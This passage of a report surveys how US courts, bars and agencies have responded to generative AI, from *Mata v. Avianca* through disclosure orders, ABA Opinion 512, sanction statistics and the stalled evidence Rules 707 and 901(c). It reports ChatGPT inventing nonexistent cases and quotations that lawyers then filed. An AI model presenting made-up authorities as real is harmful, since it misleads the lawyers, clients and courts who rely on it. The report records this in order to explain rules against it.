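Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to federal court and asked Judge P. Kevin Castel to dismiss it because Mata had missed the two-year deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period.

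Steven Schwartz did the research, although he had always practiced in state courts. His firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of search engine. According to Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz first told the chatbot to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. He then asked for supporting cases, and later typed "show me more cases", and ChatGPT responded with cases it had made up.

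Schwartz could not appear in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had checked its style and grammar but had not read any of the cases it cited, six of which did not exist. One of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over one passenger's death, becomes a complaint by a different passenger whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight, and stops without a conclusion.

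Avianca's lawyers told the court on March 15 that they could not find most of the cases, but Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the brief. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the cases, and LoDuca got extra time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. He then filed excerpts that Schwartz had compiled. Schwartz had been unable to find the full text of *Varghese* but did not tell the court. Neither lawyer admitted that ChatGPT was the source until May 25.

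On June 22, 2023, Castel held that both lawyers had violated Rule 11, the federal rule that requires lawyers to certify that what they sign has a legal basis. A nonexistent case does not provide one. Lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry before signing, and they remain responsible for the filing as long as they rely on it.

To penalize the lawyers, Castel also had to find bad faith, because he had raised the matter himself without a request from Avianca. New York's federal appeals circuit requires that finding when a judge acts on his own. When an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that the judge can punish conduct that was merely unreasonable. Castel found bad faith mainly because LoDuca had signed the brief without any inquiry and lied about the vacation, while Schwartz had hidden the failed search and told the court that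 ChatGPT merely "supplemented" his research, when it was the only source of his main arguments. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had owned up in March or April.

The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge whom ChatGPT had credited with a fake opinion. Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for help.

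Castel attached the *Varghese* text to the ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that, as a result, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, imported the fake opinion along with links to the other fake cases it cited. The databases removed the text within a few days.

### Judge Starr's certificate and its imitators

Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, responded to the problem on May 30, 2023, after newspapers had reported on Mata's lawyers but before Castel punished them. Starr required all lawyers, and people representing themselves, to file a certificate when they entered a case, attesting either that generative AI would not draft any part of their filings or that a person would check whatever it drafted against printed case reports or traditional legal databases. Starr could strike the filings of anyone who did not comply.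 He explained that chatbots invent quotations and citations and, unlike lawyers, have not sworn an oath to uphold the law.

A certificate like this might have helped in Mata's case. LoDuca had not used ChatGPT and did not know that Schwartz had, so he would have needed to ask about the research before he could honestly sign. But Starr collected the certificate at the start of a case, perhaps months before anyone wrote the relevant brief, and a busy lawyer could easily have forgotten it by then.

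Other judges soon issued their own standing orders, with quite different terms. Michael Baylson, in Philadelphia, told lawyers to disclose any use of "artificial intelligence" in preparing a filing and to certify that every citation was accurate. Read literally, the disclosure requirement could cover a grammar checker. Stephen Vaden, at the Court of International Trade, required lawyers to disclose which program they had used and which passages it had drafted, and to certify that they had not exposed confidential information. Confidentiality is a particular concern in trade cases, where companies hand over sensitive business data. Michael Newman, in Ohio, banned the use of AI in preparing filings, with an exception for search engines. A lawyer could therefore file a chatbot's draft in Dallas after checking it, but would break the rules by filing the same draft with Newman.

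The federal court for the Northern District of Texas, where Starr sits, later adopted a local rule requiring lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. The rule is more permanent than a standing order, which a judge can change or drop at any time.

### The rule the Fifth Circuit dropped

In November 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate for everyone who files there. It would have been the first AI rule for a whole federal appeals court. Filers would have certified either that they had not used generative AI to draft the document, or that a human had checked the accuracy of all the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis". The court could have struck a document with a false certificate and sanctioned whoever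 signed it.

Most of the lawyers who commented opposed the proposal. They objected that existing rules already required accurate filings and that a special certificate would discourage legitimate uses of AI. In June 2024, after considering the comments and the use of AI in legal practice, the court announced that it would not adopt a special rule "at this time". It did not explain its reasoning at length, but it reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings for accuracy and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct.

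The court acted on that warning in February 2026, when it fined a lawyer $2,500 over AI errors in *Fletcher v. Experian* without needing the abandoned rule. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court said it would probably have imposed lesser sanctions if the lawyer had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". Castel had made much the same point three years earlier.

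### Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association's ethics committee published Formal Opinion 512, its first opinion on generative AI, on July 29, 2024. Regulators in several states had already issued guidance, as Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes. An ABA opinion is only advice on how to interpret the association's Model Rules, but it is influential because most states have based their own rules on the Model Rules.

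The first duty is competence, which requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but not to become AI experts. How much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. The committee gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large number of long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool by reading a smaller set of contracts and comparing them with its summaries, the lawyer may not need to read every contract. A lawyer has more reason to check every citation in a brief, because one fake case can mislead a judge and looking up a case takes a few minutes.

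On confidentiality, the committee was most concerned about tools that learn from what users type, since one client's secrets could later appear in an answer to someone else. That could happen even inside a firm, where two lawyers may be forbidden to share information about their clients. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering client information into such a tool. The lawyer has to explain the actual risk, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The duty of communication can also require the lawyer to tell the client about AI in other situations, such as when the client asks or when the tool's output will influence an important decision in the case.

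Mata's lawyers most visibly broke their duty of candor. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement to a court and must correct an important one after discovering it. The committee told lawyers to check AI output, including citations and descriptions of cases, before filing it, and to find out whether the court requires them to disclose AI use. It did not create a general duty to tell judges about AI use.

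Senior lawyers must also supervise others' use of AI. Firm managers "must establish clear policies" on the permitted use of generative AI (quoted in Vaquill) and make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and staff follow them. That includes training people and checking a vendor's security before buying its product. LoDuca signed a brief by a colleague of more than 25 years without asking questions. A partner who does this cannot excuse the brief's errors by blaming the colleague's chatbot.

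The committee's advice on fees probably affects more clients than anything else in the opinion. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge only for time worked. If using a chatbot and carefully reviewing its output cuts a five-hour drafting job to one hour, the client owes for one hour. The rule for flat fees is less certain, but the committee warned that a flat fee based on the old, slower method may become unreasonable. Lawyers generally cannot charge a client for learning to use a tool they will use for all clients, but they can if the client asks for a particular tool and agrees to pay for the learning.

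Muchman (2024), writing in *The Bar Examiner*, called the opinion "thoughtful guidance". It is also quite flexible, and does not specify how many contracts a lawyer should test or how far to lower a flat fee.

### California and Florida compared

California and Florida, two of the states that issued guidance before the ABA, took somewhat different approaches to confidential information. The State Bar of California's practical guidance, approved in November 2023, told lawyers not to enter confidential information into a tool without adequate security and confidentiality protections, and to remove details that could identify the client. The Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1, from January 2024, relies more on the client's permission. It recommends getting the client's informed consent before using an outside company's tool if doing so would disclose confidential information.

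Suppose a lawyer wants to use an outside company's chatbot to summarize a client's medical records, and the contract guarantees that the company will not train its model on the records. In California, the lawyer would need to check the company's security and remove the client's name and other identifying details. In Florida, the lawyer would be wise to ask for the client's consent first. Under the ABA's opinion, the lawyer might not need consent, because the tool does not learn from users' input, but would still have to read the terms and judge the risk. A careful lawyer could satisfy all three by choosing a secure tool, removing identifying details and asking for the client's consent.

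Florida's opinion also covers chatbots on law firm websites. A firm should tell visitors that they are dealing with a program, not a lawyer. This helps prevent a misunderstanding like the one the FTC alleged in its case against DoNotPay. With a law firm's chatbot, though, the state bar can discipline the lawyer responsible.

California and Florida largely agree with the ABA on fees. California is the most direct, telling lawyers not to charge hourly fees for time saved by using AI.

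### The Patent Office's guidance and the influence of federal policy

The Patent and Trademark Office is one of the few federal agencies with direct power over a group of legal professionals. It licenses and can suspend the lawyers and agents who handle patent applications. On April 11, 2024, it published guidance on using AI tools in matters before it and linked the guidance to Biden's executive order.

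In his order, Biden had given the office 270 days to follow its guidance on inventorship with further guidance on AI and intellectual property. He left most of the content to the office's director and did not specifically ask for advice on lawyers' AI tools, but the office chose to include it.

The guidance restated existing duties. Under the office's regulations, people who submit a document certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents, much as under Rule 11. The office explained that simply trusting an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry. A person has to review the text and sign it, because software cannot sign. Someone who uses AI to find earlier inventions should also review the results so that the examiner does not receive a long list of irrelevant documents.

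The US Patent and Trademark Office did not create a general duty to disclose AI use, but applicants must disclose information that matters to whether they deserve a patent. This can include AI's role, such as when a named inventor's supposed contribution actually came from an AI system. This part of the 2024 document is somewhat out of date because the office replaced its inventorship guidance in November 2025, which changed the test for judging such contributions.

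Secrecy is a bigger concern in patent work than in most litigation, because an inventor who reveals an invention too early can lose the right to patent it. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office warned that an AI tool may keep what users type or share it with others. If the tool's servers are abroad, entering technical details could also violate export controls.

The April 2024 guidance appears to still be in force. Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not withdraw it, and the November 2025 notice rescinded only the guidance on inventorship. Withdrawing the April 2024 guidance would change little, because the office's regulations already require lawyers to check documents and be candid with it.

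The dates and legal foundations of the main documents show how small the role of federal AI policy was.

| Document | Date | Source of the duties | Relation to Biden's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr's certificate | May 2023 | A judge's control over cases | Five months earlier |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | June 2023 | Rule 11 and the court's inherent power | Four months earlier |
| Fifth Circuit proposal | November 2023 | The court's power over its own rules | Later, but independent of it |
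| California guidance | November 2023 | State conduct rules | Later, but independent of it |
| Florida Opinion 24-1 | January 2024 | State conduct rules | Later, but independent of it |
| Patent Office guidance | April 2024 | The office's existing regulations | Linked to it by the office |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | July 2024 | The Model Rules | Later, but independent of it |

Two federal documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework, were already available when Castel ruled in June 2023. He cited neither, and relied on Rule 11, New York's professional conduct rules and earlier court decisions. Indirect federal influence is harder to rule out for the court and bar documents issued after Biden's October 2023 order, which drew attention to AI in general. But newspapers had covered Mata's lawyers for months before the order, and the fear of invented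 cases is enough to explain why courts and bars acted.

### Fabricated citations and sanctions in 2026

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and lecturer in Paris, keeps the best-known database of court decisions about AI-generated errors. It covers cases where a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, usually fake citations, and some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that no court has noticed. Its total includes warnings as well as punishments.

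*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases from around the world by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered".

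Better tools may well be reducing the errors, but the quarterly figures are weak evidence of it. They add up to 1,390 cases for 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 on December 29, 2025. Charlotin must therefore have added more than 200 older decisions during 2026, or about a quarter of the pre-2026 cases. If the third quarter of 2026 is missing even a fifth of its decisions, its real total is about 470, slightly more than the first quarter's. Judges also rule weeks or months after a lawyer files a brief, so any improvement in the tools would take time to appear in the figures.

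In October, Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases in the database. People representing themselves accounted for 885, or 59 percent, and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Bar opinions don't cover most of the cases because they apply only to lawyers, whereas Rule 11 applies to everyone who files in a federal civil case.

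The typical penalty is modest. Of the 587 cases involving lawyers, 158 had a monetary penalty of more than $1, with a median of $3,000, and 116 led to a professional sanction. The monetary amounts combine fines with opponents' legal fees, so a high amount may mean that the other side spent many hours dealing with the errors. The largest was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon with orders in December 2025 and March 2026. The judge in that case described a coverup in which someone had deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support.

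Some of the harshest sanctions of 2026 were mainly nonfinancial. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false AI citations, which can be far worse for a client than a fine. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the attorneys who had uncovered the citations. In Massachusetts, a judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance dispute over fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In June, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months.

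Judges have also treated lawyers on the same brief differently. A Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

### Are AI disclosure rules necessary?

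Supporters of AI-specific rules can point to the growth in cases since 2023. Hundreds of lawyers made the same mistake even though Rule 11 was already in place and Castel's ruling was famous. A certificate reminds people at a useful moment, especially those without a lawyer, who may never have heard of Rule 11 and may believe, as Schwartz did, that a chatbot looks cases up. A signed and false certificate also makes punishment simpler, because the judge has much less to prove than Castel, who had to examine months of conduct to establish bad faith. A court with little time can also check filings marked as AI-assisted first.

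Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown argued against such orders in the journal *Judicature* in 2023. They thought that existing rules were enough, that the orders defined AI inconsistently, and that disclosure could discourage the use of helpful tools and reveal how lawyers prepare their cases. A lawyer who appears before many judges also has to keep track of each judge's version.

The problem of definition has become worse since then. Starr treated "traditional legal databases" as the safe alternative to generative AI, but those databases now include it. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit decided *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains even with products from trusted legal companies. In a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Varun Magesh and colleagues reported that specialist legal research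 tools gave false or misleading answers to between 17 and 33 percent of test questions. Current tools are probably better. But as more lawyers use them for routine work, judges will learn very little from a statement that AI helped with a brief.

Disclosure also gives judges the wrong information. They need to know whether the cited cases exist and support the argument. A lawyer who copies a fake case from an old memo, without knowing that a chatbot wrote it, can truthfully deny using AI. Another lawyer who drafts a whole brief with AI and checks every citation may have to file a disclosure that makes the brief look suspect.

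The Florida Supreme Court took this more direct approach in May 2026, when, according to UNC Law Library, it amended the state's court rules to require that filings verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule keeps the reminder and the simpler punishment, and it would apply to fake citations from any source. It adds a little paperwork for careful lawyers, who have already checked their citations. The Ninth Circuit used a narrower version in *Lnu*, where it imposed a two-year certification requirement only on the firm it had sanctioned.

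The argument for requiring all lawyers to certify their citations is fairly good, because it takes so little effort. The argument for requiring them all to disclose the software they use has become weaker each year. Neither kind of rule deals well with errors that UNC Law Library describes as trickier than fake cases, in which the case is real but the brief misstates what it decided. A lawyer can confirm in seconds that a case exists, but somebody has to read it to find out whether it supports the brief's argument.

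## Judges' use of AI and AI-generated evidence

Biden's executive order did not apply to the courts, so federal judges have had to decide for themselves how they and their staff may use AI and when a jury may see AI-generated evidence. Chief Justice John Roberts touched on both questions in his year-end report on the federal judiciary, dated December 31, 2023, two months after Biden signed the order.

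### The Chief Justice's report and the 2025 guidance

Roberts predicted that human judges "will be around for a while" but that AI would significantly affect their work, especially in trial courts. He hoped it would help people without lawyers find and fill in the right court forms, but worried that it could invade privacy and dehumanize the law. He wrote that tennis tournaments can leave line calls to cameras because the ball is either in or out, but a judge at a sentencing may have to decide whether an apology is sincere. Roberts also noted concerns about due process and bias when courts use AI to predict who will reoffend. His year-end report gave judges no instructions and was not binding.

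Nineteen months later, the judiciary's Administrative Office sent nonbinding interim guidance to all federal courts. The office allowed judges and staff to use AI but cautioned them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding a case, and advised particular care with novel legal questions. It reminded them that they are accountable for any work AI helped with and suggested that they consider disclosing its use. It also encouraged courts to write their own policies.

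### Two faulty rulings and a Senate inquiry

In the weeks before the guidance went out in July 2025, two federal judges issued rulings containing errors that came from AI.

Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, ruled on June 30 in a shareholders' lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. The company's lawyers then pointed out that the opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and quoted passages they did not contain. Neals withdrew the opinion on July 23. Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools on July 20. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law. Wingate replaced the order within days and at first blamed clerical errors.

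In October, Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Judges Neals and Wingate whether AI was involved, and both confirmed that it was. Neals wrote that a law school intern had done research with ChatGPT, which his chambers prohibited. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft the order. Both chambers issued the drafts before the usual review. Neals has since put the ban in writing, and Wingate has added a second reviewer and requires staff to attach printed copies of the cases they cite.

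Neals already had a stricter policy than the national guidance, and the intern broke it. A reviewer who looked up the cited cases would have caught the errors whether or not the chambers allowed AI. Peter LoDuca also failed to look up the cited cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, but judges face different consequences. Rule 11 does not cover a judge's order, and a Senate committee cannot discipline a judge. A party can ask the judge to correct a ruling or can appeal it, if someone notices the mistake.

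A judge can also use AI openly. In May 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge in Alabama, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", a question raised in an insurance dispute. The answer did not decide the case, but Newsom printed the exchange in a separate opinion, where the parties and other judges could examine it.

In late 2026 judges were still setting limits on AI use in their own chambers. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports that a panel of three judges favored practical guardrails in chambers over blanket bans and insisted that judges keep final responsibility. The three may not be typical of judges, and they spoke at a conference hosted by Everlaw, which sells AI tools to litigators. Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight* reports that misuse of AI was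 also one of the main topics at a meeting of judiciary leaders.

### How California's rule differs

Under a 2025 California rule, a court's AI policy must ban entering confidential information into public AI systems and require users to take reasonable steps to check the output. The policy must also require disclosure when a work that the court provides to the public consists entirely of AI output.

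The rule covers court staff, and judges when they do administrative work. For judges deciding cases, California adopted a separate standard that lists what they "should" do. A clerk who drafted an order with AI and did not check it would therefore violate a mandatory policy, while a judge who did the same would depart only from the standard's advice. The state's code of judicial ethics would still apply to the judge. California's approach is firmer than the federal one for staff, but similar for judges deciding cases.

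### Rule 702 and evidence without an expert

The rules of evidence are stricter about human experts than about software. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers an expert must convince the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- the expert's principles and methods are reliable;
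- the expert applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

Judges decide whether to admit expert testimony before the jury hears it, since jurors may find it hard to judge a specialist's methods. If the judge admits the testimony, the other side can cross-examine the expert.

An accountant who uses AI to analyze a company's books has to show that the AI is reliable too, but a party might not call an accountant. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* discusses a white-collar defendant who offers an AI-generated forensic accounting report to rebut the government's case. The defendant's office manager could testify that she uploaded the company's ledgers and that the program found no fake invoices. She doesn't know how the program detects them, and she isn't giving an opinion of her own, so Rule 702 may not apply to her testimony.

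The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the Judicial Conference, explained why other rules do not clearly fill this gap. The hearsay rule is designed to make witnesses available for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. A party can sometimes authenticate computer output with a written certificate, but the certificate does not show that the output is correct. Another rule requires proof that a process "produces an accurate result", but sets a much lower standard than Rule 702.

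Prosecutors could use the same gap. The committee's example was a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract reproduced by Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

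### What Rule 707 would have required

Proposed Rule 707 covered machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion coming from a witness. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The proposed rule exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as a thermometer.

The defendant with the accounting report would have had to show that the ledgers were complete, that the program could reliably detect fake invoices, and that it worked on the books of this kind of company. Test results would help, but they can mislead. A developer might test the program on 1,000 sets of books, 100 of which contained known fraud. If the program correctly cleared 870 of the 900 honest sets and wrongly cleared 20 of the fraudulent ones, about 2 percent of its "no fraud" reports would be wrong. If half of the companies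 had committed fraud and the error rates were the same, about 17 percent of those reports would be wrong. In its draft notes, the committee told judges to consider whether the tests took place in circumstances similar to the case at hand.

The notes also direct judges to ask whether someone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether the other side has received enough information to challenge it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, although an expert might overcome this by showing that the system rarely makes errors.

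### From the first vote to the October 2026 meeting

The committee approved the draft for public comment on May 2, 2025. The vote was 8–1, with the Justice Department's representative dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. On June 10, the committee's parent body, the Standing Committee, agreed to publish the draft, as Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reported. The judges wanted comments partly to find out whether they needed a rule at all.

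Five witnesses testified at the first hearing, on January 15, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described the lawyers there as skeptical. Opposition at the second hearing, on January 29, was the most extensive yet, but it seemed constructive to Overley in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It* (2026). The committee's *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) counted more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 received by the February 16 deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

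On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. Its members preferred a revised version, which differed enough from the original to need a second round of public comment. They did not publish it, choosing to discuss it first with technologists and practicing lawyers in the fall.

| | Published draft, 2025 | Revised draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | Evidence produced by "artificial intelligence", as defined in a 2020 statute |
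| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Expert to establish reliability | Not expressly required | Ordinarily required, except in "exceptional circumstances" |
| Advance notice to the other side | Discussed only in the committee's notes | Required |

The committee scheduled its fall meeting for October 15 in Boston, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explained that the accompanying symposium was to consider whether the courts needed Rule 707 and a separate draft on deepfakes, and how to make both workable. That fall, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, citing burdens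 on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. This was not a formal rejection, but neither draft has become a rule.

Even before the fall meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. For now, a judge who receives the AI accounting report has to apply the existing rules.

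### The arguments over Rule 707

The Justice Department opposed Rule 707. Elizabeth Shapiro, its representative on the committee, argued in May that trial judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. The department also feared that the rule would disrupt the use of familiar technologies that combine AI with other software. It considered the problem hypothetical, because parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts.

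A witness at the January hearings had searched for reported cases in which someone offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert, and had found none, according to the U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026). But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing AI evidence without experts. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said this was happening, especially in criminal cases.

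Both accounts can be true. Judges often admit evidence without writing an opinion, especially if nobody objects, so a search of reported cases would miss much of it. The witness also searched only for generative AI, while Rule 707 covered other kinds too. Owens gave the example of Cellebrite, software that police use to copy data from phones. A plain copy may not need an expert, but if investigators feed the data into an AI tool that infers who works with whom, the result resembles an analyst's opinion.

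The department's point about Rule 611 is less convincing. The rule lets a judge ask for an expert but does not require it, so judges could treat two defendants differently even if the same software produced the evidence against them. Prosecutors would also bear much of the burden of Rule 707, which gives the department a practical reason to prefer the current system.

Other critics feared that the rule would make matters worse. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, supported the aim but argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A party that could satisfy Rule 707 with test results might not pay for an expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who advised the committee, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To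 Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth is right that the published draft would have added a requirement where there may now be none, but a formal route for such evidence could also make lawyers more willing to offer it.

The revised draft deals with most of this concern by ordinarily requiring an expert to explain the system to the judge, but it does not require that expert to testify at trial. The jury might therefore still see the output when the other side has no one to cross-examine. The committee suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. It had considered a stricter version that required an expert at trial, but that would have made Rule 707 nearly identical to Rule 702.

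Steptoe saw an advantage for white-collar defendants, who would know exactly what they had to prove to put an AI report before a jury. But a defendant who has to hire an expert to vouch for the software may find it just as easy to hire an accountant, and the benefit would go mainly to defendants who can afford either.

Some commenters wanted requirements written specifically for AI instead of ones borrowed from Rule 702. The committee replied that AI evidence would then face different tests depending on whether an expert used it. Bellin proposes a solution through the hearsay rules instead.

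The committee's revised draft would close most of the gap in the rules. The definition of AI is the more serious obstacle. "Machine-generated" could cover an email or a fax. The replacement covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That could still include a lot of routine software, and the Justice Department uses a different definition. If the rule leads to arguments about whether each program is AI, they could take up much of the time it was supposed to save.

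### Deepfakes and draft Rule 901(c)

In a Rule 707 case, everyone knows the evidence came from a machine, whereas a deepfake is a fabricated recording that one side presents as genuine. The judge must then consider authenticity under Rule 901, which sets a low standard. The party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is.

An employee suing over threats might play a voicemail from a manager, and the manager might claim that someone cloned the voice with AI. Today a coworker could usually get the recording to the jury by testifying that she recognizes the manager's voice, even though a good clone would fool her too.

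Draft Rule 901(c) has two steps. The manager would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated the voicemail, such as phone records showing no call that evening. Calling it a deepfake would not be enough. The employee would then have to persuade the judge that the voicemail was more likely than not genuine, perhaps by producing the phone that received it. The coworker's testimony would ordinarily not meet that standard. If the judge admitted the voicemail, the manager could still tell the jury it was fake.

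In 2025 the committee held this draft in reserve so that the judiciary could act quickly if deepfakes became a problem, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. Having a text ready saves drafting time, but the rule would still have to go through years of review. In May 2026 the chair, Judge Jesse Furman, noted that even if the committee published the draft that summer, it could not take effect until December 1, 2028.

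Deepfake disputes still seem to be rare in federal court. The Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges, and 931 of them (45 percent) responded. Only 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge, though the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged or discovered. Of the other judges, 82 percent said they would require some initial showing before looking into a challenge, as the draft would, and a narrow majority favored amending the rules. One judge described a defendant who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after fabricating a recording that got another person indicted.

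Several committee members doubted that deepfakes needed a special rule, since courts have always dealt with forgeries and presenting fake evidence is already a crime. Furman thought deepfakes were different because they are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to jurors. Shapiro warned that the rule could encourage defendants to raise deepfake claims at the last minute, forcing prosecutors to find experts mid-trial. Furman also thought a defendant might be able to meet the rule's first step just by swearing not to be the person in a video.

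Shapiro also asked how anyone could meet the first step if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts rules for the committee, answered that the evidence could come from outside the recording, such as from the device that held it or the genuine files stored around it. That would help the manager with the phone records, but not someone facing a perfect fake with no suspicious history. Such a recording would reach the jury under the same low standard as today.

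In October 2026, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could challenge American courts, which may have no reliable way to spot them, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

Federal AI policy had two small effects on the committee's work. The committee took the draft's definition of "generative artificial intelligence" from Executive Order 14110. Capra told members in May 2026 that the language was "already in the law", although Trump had revoked the order 16 months before. The committee was still free to use the wording. Trump's AI Action Plan also led the Justice Department to prepare a survey of administrative law judges, who preside over agency hearings, about the fake evidence they see and whether they need a rule or training. Many people in those hearings have no lawyer, and some may submit forged medical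 reports to claim benefits.

### AI in 559 federal court opinions

*Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, July 2026), a University of Washington study, gives a broader view of how AI comes up in federal courts. The researchers searched a government database for opinions that mentioned AI in their first ten pages. They found 727 and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 opinions from 2006 to 2026. They developed categories by reading small batches of cases, then had GPT-5 sort the rest. Two people checked 50 of the results and largely agreed with the model.

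The number of AI-related cases has more than doubled since 2023. The researchers based their breakdown by topic on 469 relevant cases:

| Main topic | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 28.8% |
| AI used in legal proceedings | 27.1% |
| Consumer protection | 18.3% |
| Data protection | 9.2% |
| Harmful conduct | 8.1% |
| Justice and equity, including discrimination | 4.7% |
| Anti-competitive conduct | 3.8% |

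Yu and Hutson concluded that courts mostly apply existing legal doctrines to AI instead of making new law for it. They also compared the cases with a public database of AI incidents and found large gaps between the harms people report and those that reach court. Someone harmed by AI needs a claim that existing law recognizes, which is easier to find for a company with a patent than for a person treated unfairly by an algorithm. The sample includes only written opinions in one database and would miss a case in which the judge wrote "algorithm" or "facial recognition" but never mentioned AI.

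The study categorizes cases by topic, technology, litigant and legal argument, but does not track how often judges cite executive orders, OMB memos or NIST's framework, so it does not show that courts draw on federal AI policy. Courts' reliance on existing doctrines suggests that such citations rarely decide cases. Judges also had few chances to consider the rules for agencies' own AI. Excluding cases about AI in legal proceedings, government bodies were the defendants in only 7 percent of disputes and companies in 77 percent.

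## State AI laws on legal services and the federal effort to override them

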